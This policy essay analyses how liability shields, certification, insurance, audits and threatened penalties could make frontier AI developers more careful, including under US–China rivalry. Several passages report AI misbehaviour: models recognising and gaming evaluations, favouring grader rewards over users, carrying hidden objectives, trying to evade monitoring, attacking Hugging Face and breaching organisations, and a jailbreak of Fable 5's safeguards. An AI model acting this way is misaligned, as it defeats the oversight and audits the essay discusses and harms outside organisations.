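The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued in its analysis that certified developers would have little reason to do more than the standard required, and that companies using their models would have a reason not to look for dangers, because finding them could make later harm seem intentional.

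In the worked example, suppose the standard requires a precaution that costs 6 and cuts the chance of failure from 10 percent to 5 percent. Without certification, the owners refuse the precaution because it reduces their expected loss by only 5. With certification, they pay 6 and have a 5 percent chance of losing 40, for a total expected cost of 8. They would expect to lose 10 if they did nothing, so they seek certification and the chance of failure halves. Protection from claims could persuade them to accept any such precaution costing less than 8.

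Now suppose that the required precaution costs only 4, so the owners would have taken it even without the scheme. Suppose also that a second precaution, which the standard doesn't require, costs 2.5 and cuts the chance of failure from 5 percent to 2 percent. Owners who are still liable would take it because it reduces their expected loss by 3, but certified owners wouldn't because it reduces theirs by only 1.2. The scheme therefore raises the chance of failure from 2 percent to 5 percent.

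The scheme therefore improves safety only if the standard requires substantially more than developers would do under ordinary law. Ordinary law leaves plenty of room for this because it makes owners pay for so little of the harm that a catastrophe would do to outsiders. But if the standard only codified current practice, developers would gain legal protection without becoming any safer. Ball's exception for gross negligence helps a little, since a developer that ignores a known danger could still be taken to court.

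### Would certifiers compete by being lenient?

A careless developer has every reason to look for a lenient certifier. As with the IMF's credit lines, developers benefit from taking care only if a careless one has more than a one in three chance of losing its protection before an accident.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted a race to the bottom, because certifiers competing for clients have a reason to lower their standards. Ball expects competition to keep costs down and encourage better testing methods. His safeguard is a rule that all of a certifier's clients lose protection together, which gives each client a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. He admits that this rule is "a blunt instrument".

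The threat may also be weak. Suppose three careless developers share a lenient certifier. Each has an expected cost of 4 a year, 2 less than if it took care, but has a 19 percent chance of losing its protection because one of the other two causes an accident. Without protection, its best option is to take care, at an expected total cost of 9 a year, 5 more than before. The expected penalty is therefore just under 1 for each year without protection, so it exceeds the saving of 2 only if the developers must wait more than two years for a new certificate. If they could simply move to another certifier, the threat would have little effect.

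The commission might also hesitate to revoke the certifier's licence. If every leading developer used the same certifier, revocation would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Acharya and Yorulmazer found the same problem with banks, where a regulator can be strict with one but not with all of them. Developers would then be safest with the most popular certifier, even if it was lax.

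Under SB 813 as signed, auditors can charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the state can suspend an auditor over conflicts of interest or doubts about its competence. Auditors may still want to be hired again, which gives them a reason to be lenient. BSA, a software industry group, objected in August 2026 that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for auditors. These weaknesses matter less now that the law offers so little protection, because a lenient audit is worth less to a developer.

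### Insurance and charity hazard

Mandatory insurance would leave victims' claims in place and ensure there was money to pay them. It could also persuade owners to take the precaution from the first worked example, which costs 20 and is worth 50 to society but only 5 to them, because they don't pay the 900 that a failure costs outsiders. Suppose the law makes them insure 400 of that loss. A fair premium is 40 if they are careless and 20 if they are careful. The precaution now saves them 20 in premiums as well as the original 5, so they take it. They would take it even if they were certain that the state would cover 60 percent of their own loss, because it would still save them 22.

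Owners who are free to choose their cover might buy too little insurance because they expect others to help them after a loss, a problem known as charity hazard. If a developer expects the state to cover 60 of its loss after an accident, it has no reason to pay an insurer 3 a year for the same cover. It then also avoids the insurer's inspections, so an expected bailout can remove a private check on safety as well as weaken the owners' own incentive to prevent accidents.

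Insurance has its own moral hazard, since an insured developer pays for less of the damage it causes. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect a customer, base its premium on its own risk, leave it to bear part of each loss, or refuse to pay if it was grossly negligent. His review of other industries also includes failures, such as insurers that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to hide information.

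Trout finds insurance most promising for accidents that could be catastrophic for people other than the customer. Buyers harmed by a product can go elsewhere, so the market already gives the company some reason to protect them, but much less reason to protect outsiders. He also thinks an insurer could help correct problems in frontier AI. Developers are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and each pays the full cost of safety research that also benefits its rivals.

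Trout doesn't expect the right kind of insurance to appear on its own. He proposes an insurance mandate limited to catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. One specialised insurer would cover a few major developers, and ideally they would own it together, as the nuclear utilities own theirs. He would bar developers from meeting the mandate through pure captives, which are insurers that cover only their own parent company.

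A single insurer would have no rival to undercut it, and a small group of owners would have good reason to watch each other. Five developers sharing the $4.5 billion loss from the nuclear example would each pay $900 million, compared with about $47 million per reactor. But one accident might hurt the whole industry just when the insurer needed money from every developer.

The insurance route also conflicts with Ball's proposal. If victims couldn't sue a developer over misuse, the developer wouldn't need to insure against those claims, and insurers would have no reason to inspect its safeguards. Trout thinks insurance works best if the law makes the developer liable regardless of fault, or makes it the only party liable. A legislature could combine the two schemes only if it kept developers liable for the harms it wanted insurers to police.

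### Pricing a risk with no history

Insurers would have almost no past catastrophes to work from. As the deposit insurance example showed, it could take more than a century to tell careful developers from careless ones by their failures. But nuclear insurers faced the same difficulty in the 1950s and still offered limited cover. Insurers can estimate a risk by working through how an accident might happen, and they can cap what they will pay.

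The premium doesn't have to be accurate to make developers more careful. In the example above, the 20-point gap between the two premiums could shrink to just over 15 and the precaution would still be worthwhile. But the insurer must be able to tell which developer is more careful. Otherwise it will charge both the same, and insurance will pay victims without improving safety.

The state would probably end up paying for losses above the limit private insurers accept, as Sam Altman predicted when he called the government "the insurer of last resort". One American precedent is terrorism insurance. Insurers largely withdrew from that market after September 2001, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the largest losses with them. The government charges nothing in advance for its share and can recover money from policyholders afterwards, so careful building owners pay no less for this part of the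 cover than careless ones.

Trout's earlier paper *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the state charge for its cover in advance. Developers would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay risk-based fees. Since nobody has data on such catastrophes, the state would survey experts, including the developers' own, to estimate the risk. To encourage honesty, it would reward answers that were more common than the experts had predicted. The fees could help fund safety research.

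Developers would have a large financial stake in these estimates. For a catastrophe that did $10 trillion of damage, a fair fee would be $1 billion a year if the annual chance was one in 10,000, and $10 billion if it was one in 1,000. A developer's experts could save their employer far more by giving low answers than they were likely to earn by giving honest ones. Independent experts would be less tempted, but they would know less about the models. Officials would also find it hard to defend a $10 billion fee based on a survey when the developers insisted that $1 billion was enough.

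## What would count as verified safety conduct

Certifiers, insurers and government lenders would all have to tell careful developers from careless ones. To do so, they need a condition that someone other than the developer can check before an accident, and that is hard to meet without becoming safer.

The last requirement is the easiest to get wrong. In the first worked example, a developer that qualifies for support without making the safety effort gets a payoff 2 higher than a careful one. If impressing the auditors reduced its payoff by only 1, it would fake the safety effort instead of making it. The condition makes developers more careful only if faking reduces their payoff by more than 2.

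### Procedures, test results and incidents

A state could require a developer to follow its own safety framework, which states the catastrophic risks the company looks for and what it will do about them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent. The scores measure what companies promise, which may differ from what they do.

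The vague wording is a bigger obstacle than the low scores. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and no auditor can show that a company failed to consider something. California's SB 53, a law separate from the audit bill SB 813, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody is sure what counts as a violation.

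The state could instead write the procedure, and information security is probably the best place to start. For example, it could hire hackers to try to steal a decoy file that the developer stores alongside its model weights. Outsiders would run the test before any real theft, and the surest way to pass would be to have good defences. But the test would cover only theft, and a developer with excellent security can still release a dangerous model.

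Test results cover more risks but are easier to distort. Suppose a state requires that a model leave its monitoring on when given the chance to switch it off in a simulated office. Outsiders can run this test before release, but a pass is weak evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since then.

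Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research with OpenAI which found that models also behave differently when they recognise a test. The same research found that, as training continues, models can increasingly prioritise what a grader seems to reward over what users ask for. A developer could therefore, without meaning to cheat, end up with a model that behaves well mainly in tests.

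Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to relying on tests at release at all. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of the decisions they made throughout its development, as well as the tests it passed. Safety arguments written at the end can become "paper safety", a formality that approves a decision already made. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, avoids part of this problem by assessing companies instead of single models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at how developers use and monitor AI internally, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model.

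An incident record at least documents real events, but a developer can have a cleaner record because it tests less. The best-known incident so far, the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began inside a test. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

Counting incidents has a similar weakness. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That count could mean that OpenAI is careless, or that it runs many agents and monitors them closely. To compare OpenAI with a rival, the state would need to know how much each company used its agents and how much of that use it monitored.

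### How accurate an audit has to be

Auditors can wrongly fail a careful developer or wrongly pass a careless one. Write *a* for the share of careful developers they fail and *b* for the share of careless ones they pass, and assume for now that the state always refuses support to a developer that failed its audit. In the first worked example, cover is worth 3 to a careful developer and 6 to a careless one. The expected costs are:

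careful developer = 6 + 3 × *a*

careless developer = 10 − 6 × *b*

Developers benefit from taking care only if *b*, the share of careless developers that auditors pass, is below (4 − 3 × *a*) / 6, where *a* is the share of careful developers that auditors wrongly fail. If auditors wrongly fail 10 percent of careful developers, they must pass fewer than about 62 percent of careless ones to meet this condition.

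Auditors would need to catch only about two careless developers in five, but this standard becomes much stricter if owners doubt that the state will act on the audit results.

| Careful developers wrongly failed | Most careless developers the audit can pass, if the state always refuses | The same, if it refuses half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 62% | 28% |
| 30% | 52% | 18% |

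Wrongly passing a careless developer weakens the incentive to be careful twice as much as wrongly failing a careful one, because the careless developer is twice as likely to need state support. But wrongly failing a sound company could also start a run by its lenders, as losing an IMF credit line could for a country, and the formula leaves this out.

There are too few developers to work out these error rates from past audits, but the state could estimate them by giving auditors a model with a deliberate fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. Four teams are far too few to give an error rate, but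 the result suggests that accuracy depends heavily on access.

### Who checks developers in late 2026

The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 has four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an external auditor or evaluator, and appoints an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord is voluntary, and it doesn't specify an official auditor or a common method. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

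Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. A company with weak controls could therefore pass, as long as they did what the company intended.

Some developers have also let outside evaluators work inside their offices. The table compares the terms of these arrangements with those of the accord and the Hugging Face investigation.

| Checker | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
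|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the accord | Left to each company | The company hires the auditor | Reports go to a board committee |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic chose METR, which takes no payment | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for four months | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can talk to | Two public reports, with redactions at OpenAI's request |
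| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks | OpenAI approves Transluce's team, which takes no payment | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Hugging Face investigators | Six days on site at OpenAI | Three researchers from two non-profits | Published their findings in August |

Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators are the strongest. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment, although developers give it free use of their models. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms took some bargaining, as both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish,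 according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report.

METR has already published an uncomfortable report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The report, dated 5 November, led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But METR has only six people at Anthropic. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is right about the scale, though such a team downgraded Silicon Valley Bank too late.

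In September, Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November, but they have much less access than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will at least report which requests OpenAI declined, and OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive Transluce's full findings. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

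The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessments may reveal a great deal about OpenAI's models, but a state that had made its support conditional on OpenAI following its own procedures would still not know whether the company had done so.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard it is to reconstruct an incident afterwards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on site and then invited them back twice. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents'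 output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Their report is still the most detailed outside account of such an incident, but they could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access.

State laws are starting to make audits more regular. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which should eventually produce results that outsiders can compare from year to year. California will keep a register of approved auditors, but audits there remain voluntary.

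Government testers don't need developers' fees, but those in the United States do need developers' cooperation. In June President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. They finished it by 1 August, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release. If state support depended on a secret standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had relaxed that standard for a favoured company.

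These arrangements are too new to carry much weight in a decision about support. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar point about a proposed federal framework that would require developers to meet safety requirements before they could sell to the government. It argues that the framework's audits and purchasing rule depend on earlier steps that the proposal never sets out.

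### When honesty costs a developer its support

A developer that can lose support over an incident has a reason to hide it. Suppose a careful developer discovers that one of its models has tried to evade monitoring. If it reports the incident, it will lose a year's cover, worth 3. If it says nothing, it has a one in five chance of being found out and losing the same amount, so its expected loss is only 0.6. The condition would then deprive the state of the warnings it most needs.

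The state could penalise concealment instead of the incident. A developer that reported an incident might still lose 1 from bad publicity, so with the same one in five chance of discovery, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed 5. Losing two years' cover, worth 6, would be enough, but losing one year's would not. If half of all concealed incidents were discovered, any penalty above 2 would be enough.

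Employees are the people most likely to reveal unsafe conduct, if they can talk safely. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside work on safety. thezvi warns that, justified or not, the dismissals may discourage others. Under Apollo's terms, an assessor approached by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. A state could make such interviews a condition of support, along with a ban on retaliation against staff who speak to assessors.

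American aviation protects safety reports by having one agency collect them and another penalise violations. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but the waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. For AI, a body with NASA's role could collect reports of near misses and publish the lessons without naming the developer.

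Protection for companies that report incidents works only if every authority respects it. In November the president's AI task force proposed leniency for companies that report in good faith, and that same month California sued OpenAI over its incidents. A developer's lawyers would probably advise against reporting as long as a report to one government could be used as evidence by another.

A developer that reports everything could keep its state support despite repeated incidents. The state should set a deadline for fixing each reported weakness and withdraw support from a developer that misses the deadline. An auditor can check whether a repair works, and the developer would lose support for leaving a known danger in place, not for reporting it.

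## Whether a state would withhold support from an AI developer during rivalry with China

An audit may show that a developer has missed a safety deadline, but officials still have to decide whether to withdraw state support. In the United States, competition with China would probably be their strongest reason not to. The argument that they would keep supporting the developer has five steps.

1. The government wants American developers to lead the world in AI.
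2. Withholding support from one of them slows it down.
3. China gains when a leading American developer slows down.
4. Officials will therefore excuse a developer that breaks a safety condition.
5. Developers can see this coming, so the condition does not make them more careful.

Rivalry with China adds to the time-inconsistency problem by giving a state another reason not to follow through on a threat to withhold support from an AI developer. The IMF's leniency towards its donors' allies suggests that this worry is realistic.

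In the worked example, *h* is the chance that the state refuses to rescue a failing developer that broke the condition, and owners take care only if *h* is above one third. A refusal costs the public 30 more than a rescue, so officials will refuse only if they think enforcing the condition is worth more than 30, for instance because it keeps other developers careful. Suppose the owners think officials might value enforcement at anything from 0 to 60, with every figure equally likely. Then *h* is one half, and the owners take care. If officials also believe that a refusal would give China an advantage worth 15, they will refuse only if they value enforcement at more than 45. *h* then falls to one quarter, and the owners no longer take care. If officials put China's advantage at 30, *h* is zero.

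How far *h* falls depends on how much the country would lose by penalising one developer and on whether the penalty has to be as drastic as refusing a rescue.

### Could other developers take over?

When David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025, he said that other developers would replace one that failed. If he was right, the country would lose little by penalising a single company.

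The main objection is that the developers depend on many of the same suppliers and lenders. Romm, Ember and Smith report in *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go* that Nvidia makes most of the developers' chips and also helps to finance the industry, and that nearly all of the 19 officials at the Federal Reserve's October 2026 meeting mentioned the possible damage if AI investments disappointed. A draft congressional resolution by Casar (2026) puts the debt of AI-related firms in the trillions of dollars, much of it owed to private lenders that disclose little. If those lenders became afraid to lend, the companies that were supposed to replace a failed developer could run out of money at the same time.

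A safety sanction usually affects only one developer, so Sacks's claim is a better argument for enforcing safety conditions than for expecting the state to let the whole industry collapse. The argument for enforcement fails if every leading developer breaks the same condition, because the state would then have no compliant leading developer to rely on.

### How much would China gain?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The gap may have narrowed since then. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported in June that China was getting closer to having a competitor to Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, and that freely downloadable Chinese models already rivalled Claude Opus 4.8.

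A short lead over China makes officials more nervous about any delay, but a sanction on one company may barely reduce that lead. Suppose the leading American developer is two months ahead of the next American one and seven months ahead of China. Even if a sanction stopped the leader's work completely, the second developer would reach the same level two months later, and the American lead would still be five months. A sanction that delayed the leader by three weeks would shorten the American lead by at most three weeks. The loss is large only when one developer is far ahead of its domestic competitors, or when they cannot get the chips and staff to carry on at the same pace.

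Developers sometimes voluntarily accept delays longer than a three-week penalty. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company would put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead. OpenAI's leaders asked the same day for shared safety standards, so that careful developers would not fall behind careless ones. Both companies would find it awkward to argue that a three-week penalty would lose the race.

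The government has also taken risks with the American lead for other reasons. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China. Supporters say such sales weaken China's incentive to make its own chips, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026), a Reuters report. They may be right, but the chips also help Chinese developers train models. A government that accepts this trade-off could also accept a short delay at one American company, if it cared enough about the safety condition.

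### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government penalised a leading developer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity users. Three days later the government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, and calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

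Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company also complained that the order did not explain the government's concern in detail. According to Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026), it said that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

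The Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The department lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also made four commitments:

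- to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards
- to tell the government quickly about serious ways round those safeguards
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Axios noted that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, so these commitments may not have been formal conditions.

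The episode counts against the claim that officials will always excuse a leading developer. The government made Anthropic's newest product unavailable for 18 days, even though the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that the risk of another shutdown could have disrupted Anthropic's share sale. That gave the government far more power over the company than a single contract would. In the worked example, a penalty has to cost careless owners 2 percent of what they would lose in a failure, or about $19 billion at Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion.

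But competition with other countries gave officials a reason to impose this penalty. They feared that hostile users could get round the safeguards, so acting against Anthropic looked like a way to protect the United States. Officials would have a similar reason to enforce a condition requiring developers to guard their model weights, since a theft could give China an American model. They would have no such reason to penalise a developer that skipped lengthy tests for loss of control. The government also hadn't published a standard that Anthropic could have met beforehand. A developer that fears an unexplained order may take more care in general, but it can't tell which precautions would protect it.

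### Boeing's suspension from launch contracts

The US government has previously punished a military supplier that it could not easily do without. In July 2003 the US Air Force concluded that Boeing had held thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's confidential documents while the two companies competed for satellite launches. The Air Force moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, from Boeing to Lockheed and suspended three Boeing units from new government contracts.

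The suspension lasted about 20 months, until March 2005. The Air Force granted waivers for some launch work in the meantime because it still needed Boeing's rockets. The $1 billion equalled about 2 percent of Boeing's 2003 revenue, so the company was never in danger of failing. Boeing's offence had nothing to do with safety, and the Air Force did not think it was in a race measured in months. Still, the case suggests that dependence on a supplier can reduce a penalty without cancelling it.

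The Air Force could penalize Boeing because Lockheed had a rival rocket. In May 2005 the two companies announced a merger of their launch businesses, and the merged company began work in December 2006. For years afterwards, only it could launch the military's heaviest satellites, so the Air Force could not have punished it by moving those launches to another company.

Penalties of this size can be more effective than a threat of ruin, because officials are more likely to carry them out. In the worked example, owners who are certain of a rescue gain 2 by skipping the safety effort. Suppose the state can cost a careless developer 4 by delaying payments or withholding contracts. If it does this 60 percent of the time, carelessness costs the owners 2.4 on average, so they make the effort. A one-in-ten chance that the state would refuse to rescue them costs careless owners only 0.6.

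### Promises not to bail out AI companies

Politicians have so far focused on the threat of financial ruin. On 28 October 2026, two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, unveiled a resolution against bailouts for AI companies (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). The draft would have Congress refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to firms that face insolvency because of stress in the AI market, and to their lenders. Failing companies would go through bankruptcy. The draft also asks Congress to help workers and others harmed by a crash.

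Senator Adam Schiff planned to introduce a similar resolution in the Senate after the Thanksgiving break, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). He had already written in the *Wall Street Journal* that no AI company was too big to fail. By 4 December there was no sign that he had done so.

Neither resolution would bind anyone. The House version also lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters would have to introduce it again. But their party will then hold large majorities in both chambers, and a rescue on the scale of 2008 would need new money from Congress. This makes their pledge more believable than Sacks's, since a presidential adviser can't vote on such a law. A conservative opinion piece, Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), urges Republicans to adopt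 the same position.

Members of Congress who oppose a bailout in calm times may still change their minds in a crisis, as the House did within four days in 2008.

A government could also keep a promise of no bailouts and still support a struggling industry through looser rules, as Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer point out in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. They argue that a bill to speed up permits for data centres is a covert bailout, though that stretches the term, since healthy developers would benefit too. The Casar–Waters wording would rule out exceptional treatment for a failing firm, but not a general change in the law.

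The pledges also don't cover safety. They deal with companies that fail in a market crash, so a developer that broke a safety condition while still solvent could keep its contracts, sites and guarantees.

### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 the Trump administration had to decide how much disruption it would accept at Nvidia, a company it considered vital. The case shows how officials reacted when a penalty for one executive coincided with a fall in the stock market. It doesn't show what the government would do about a failing AI developer, because Nvidia wasn't seeking a rescue from insolvency and doesn't train frontier models to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic.

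Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping restricted Nvidia chips reach China. IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors* reports that Nvidia announced the resignation on 12 November and that its chairman said on 17 November that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. The directors voted unanimously to reinstate him on 22 November.

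President Trump had lobbied Nvidia's board to take Jensen Huang back as chief executive, with help from Vice President JD Vance and two cabinet secretaries. Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top*, an Associated Press story, reports that one of those secretaries, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia the week before. *Fortune* quoted Bessent as saying that if Nvidia were a bank, "a lot of the executives would be removed". In 2009, by contrast, the government forced out General Motors' chief executive.

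Trump gave several reasons for pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang. He said that a Chinese company might have hired Huang, whom he described as uniquely knowledgeable, and that the United States might then have fallen behind. Asked whether the stock market had influenced him, he replied, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term." *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate Huang* (Casiano and Sorace, 2026) reported that he claimed on 1 December to have prevented a "market collapse". Nvidia's shares had risen more than 30 percent on the day the company announced Huang's return, adding about $1 trillion to its value.

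The White House also said it had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and did not consider him a security risk. Critics in both parties disagreed with the decision. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Huang's return did not solve the problem of chips reaching China. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, told Romm and colleagues that people now saw Nvidia as too big to fail and Huang as "too important to fire".

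The government still took some enforcement action. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist on the day Nvidia announced Huang's return. According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), Trump also said that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation into export controls. This is hard to reconcile with his reported assurance to the board that the administration would not punish the company for possible breaches.

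Nvidia is harder to replace than any single AI developer, so its treatment probably shows the most leniency a developer could expect. The stock market's influence on the decision is more worrying. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public, so investors would react to a serious sanction within minutes, and a president who watches the market closely would see the losses long before any benefit to safety.

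Together with the Fable and Boeing cases, this suggests that *h* is close to zero when refusing support would ruin a company that many others depend on, especially while share prices are falling. The chance of a temporary, limited penalty for a developer with capable competitors seems considerably higher. These estimates rest on three very different cases, and in none did the government penalise a developer for neglecting a safety test unrelated to security.

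### Ways to make enforcement more likely

Congress could put the conditions and penalties into a statute, so that officials would need a legal reason to excuse a breach. The statute would almost certainly include a national security waiver, and competition with China would be the obvious reason to use it. Congress could make each waiver expire after 90 days and require officials to publish their reasons for granting it. It could also let competitors enforce the law. Companies can already challenge many federal contract awards, and a developer that has paid for its own precautions has good reason to object when a careless rival wins a contract. An agency might avoid this by using a classified contract, or a type of agreement that competitors can't easily challenge.

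An independent body would have less reason to protect national champions. In the Fable case, the Commerce Department issued the order and also housed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. If they had made the decision independently, they might never have suspended the model. Independence would make a penalty depend more on technical evidence, though it would not always lead to stricter enforcement. A president could still appoint sympathetic members or cut the body's budget. Another department could give the developer the support that the body had refused, much as a nuclear company can seek authorisation from the Department of Energy instead of the NRC.

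Automatic, graduated penalties would not require officials to make a new decision after each breach. A contract could hold back a tenth of each monthly payment while a known weakness remained unrepaired, then a fifth after three months. Small deductions would do little damage to the American lead, so officials would have less reason to waive them. But officials could still delay the finding that triggers the penalty. The IMF left Colombia's review unfinished, and American examiners took nearly a year to downgrade Silicon Valley Bank. The contract should therefore apply the penalty from the date an independent auditor reports the weakness, whether or not an official has confirmed it.

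Penalizing executives could leave the company's research unaffected. Huang's return suggests dismissal is a weak threat when the government considers the executive irreplaceable. Threatening to take some of an executive's shares is more credible, because the executive can keep working. But the company could undo the penalty by awarding new shares or a larger bonus the next year. A ban on compensating executives for such losses would help, though a board could disguise the compensation as ordinary pay.

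The government could also keep several suppliers ready. It would have to pay for some capacity it didn't need in ordinary years, and make sure its departments could switch models quickly. This would make conditions easier to enforce, as Lockheed's rocket did in 2003. But suppliers can merge, and even separate developers may all depend on Nvidia or all break the same condition. The government could guard against the last problem by introducing a demanding condition only once at least two developers have shown they can meet it, although each would then have some reason to hope the others failed.

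If the United States and China agreed to delay any developer that failed a shared safety test, neither government would have to fear that its own enforcement was helping the other. A two-month delay for the leading developer in each country would leave a seven-month American lead unchanged. A government trying to evade the agreement would probably pass its own developers too easily or let them continue in secret. Inspectors could find large data centres fairly easily, but they would need much closer access to tell whether a developer had taken a test honestly or secretly resumed training a model that failed.
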